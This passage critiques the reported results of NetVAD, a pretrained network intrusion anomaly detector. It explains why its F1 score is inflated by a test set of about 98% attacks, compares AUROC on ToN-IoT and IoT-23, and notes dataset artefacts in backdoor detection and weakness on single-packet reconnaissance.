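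That score is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every flow as an attack would give an F1 of about 0.99. The reported precision and false-alarm rate imply that about 98% of the test flows were attacks. AUROC is more informative because it does not depend on the share of attacks. NetVAD's AUROC was 0.980, compared with 0.953 for a standard anomaly detector without pretraining. On a second dataset, IoT-23, NetVAD scored 0.840 and the standard detector scored 0.692.

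Fürst and colleagues conclude that pretraining was essential, but some of NetVAD's successes are still due to the dataset. It caught 99.4% of the backdoor flows in ToN-IoT, but the version without pretraining caught 99.3%, and Flood and colleagues had found that those attacks targeted closed ports and never succeeded. NetVAD also had trouble detecting single-packet reconnaissance, since one packet contains very little information about flow behaviour.
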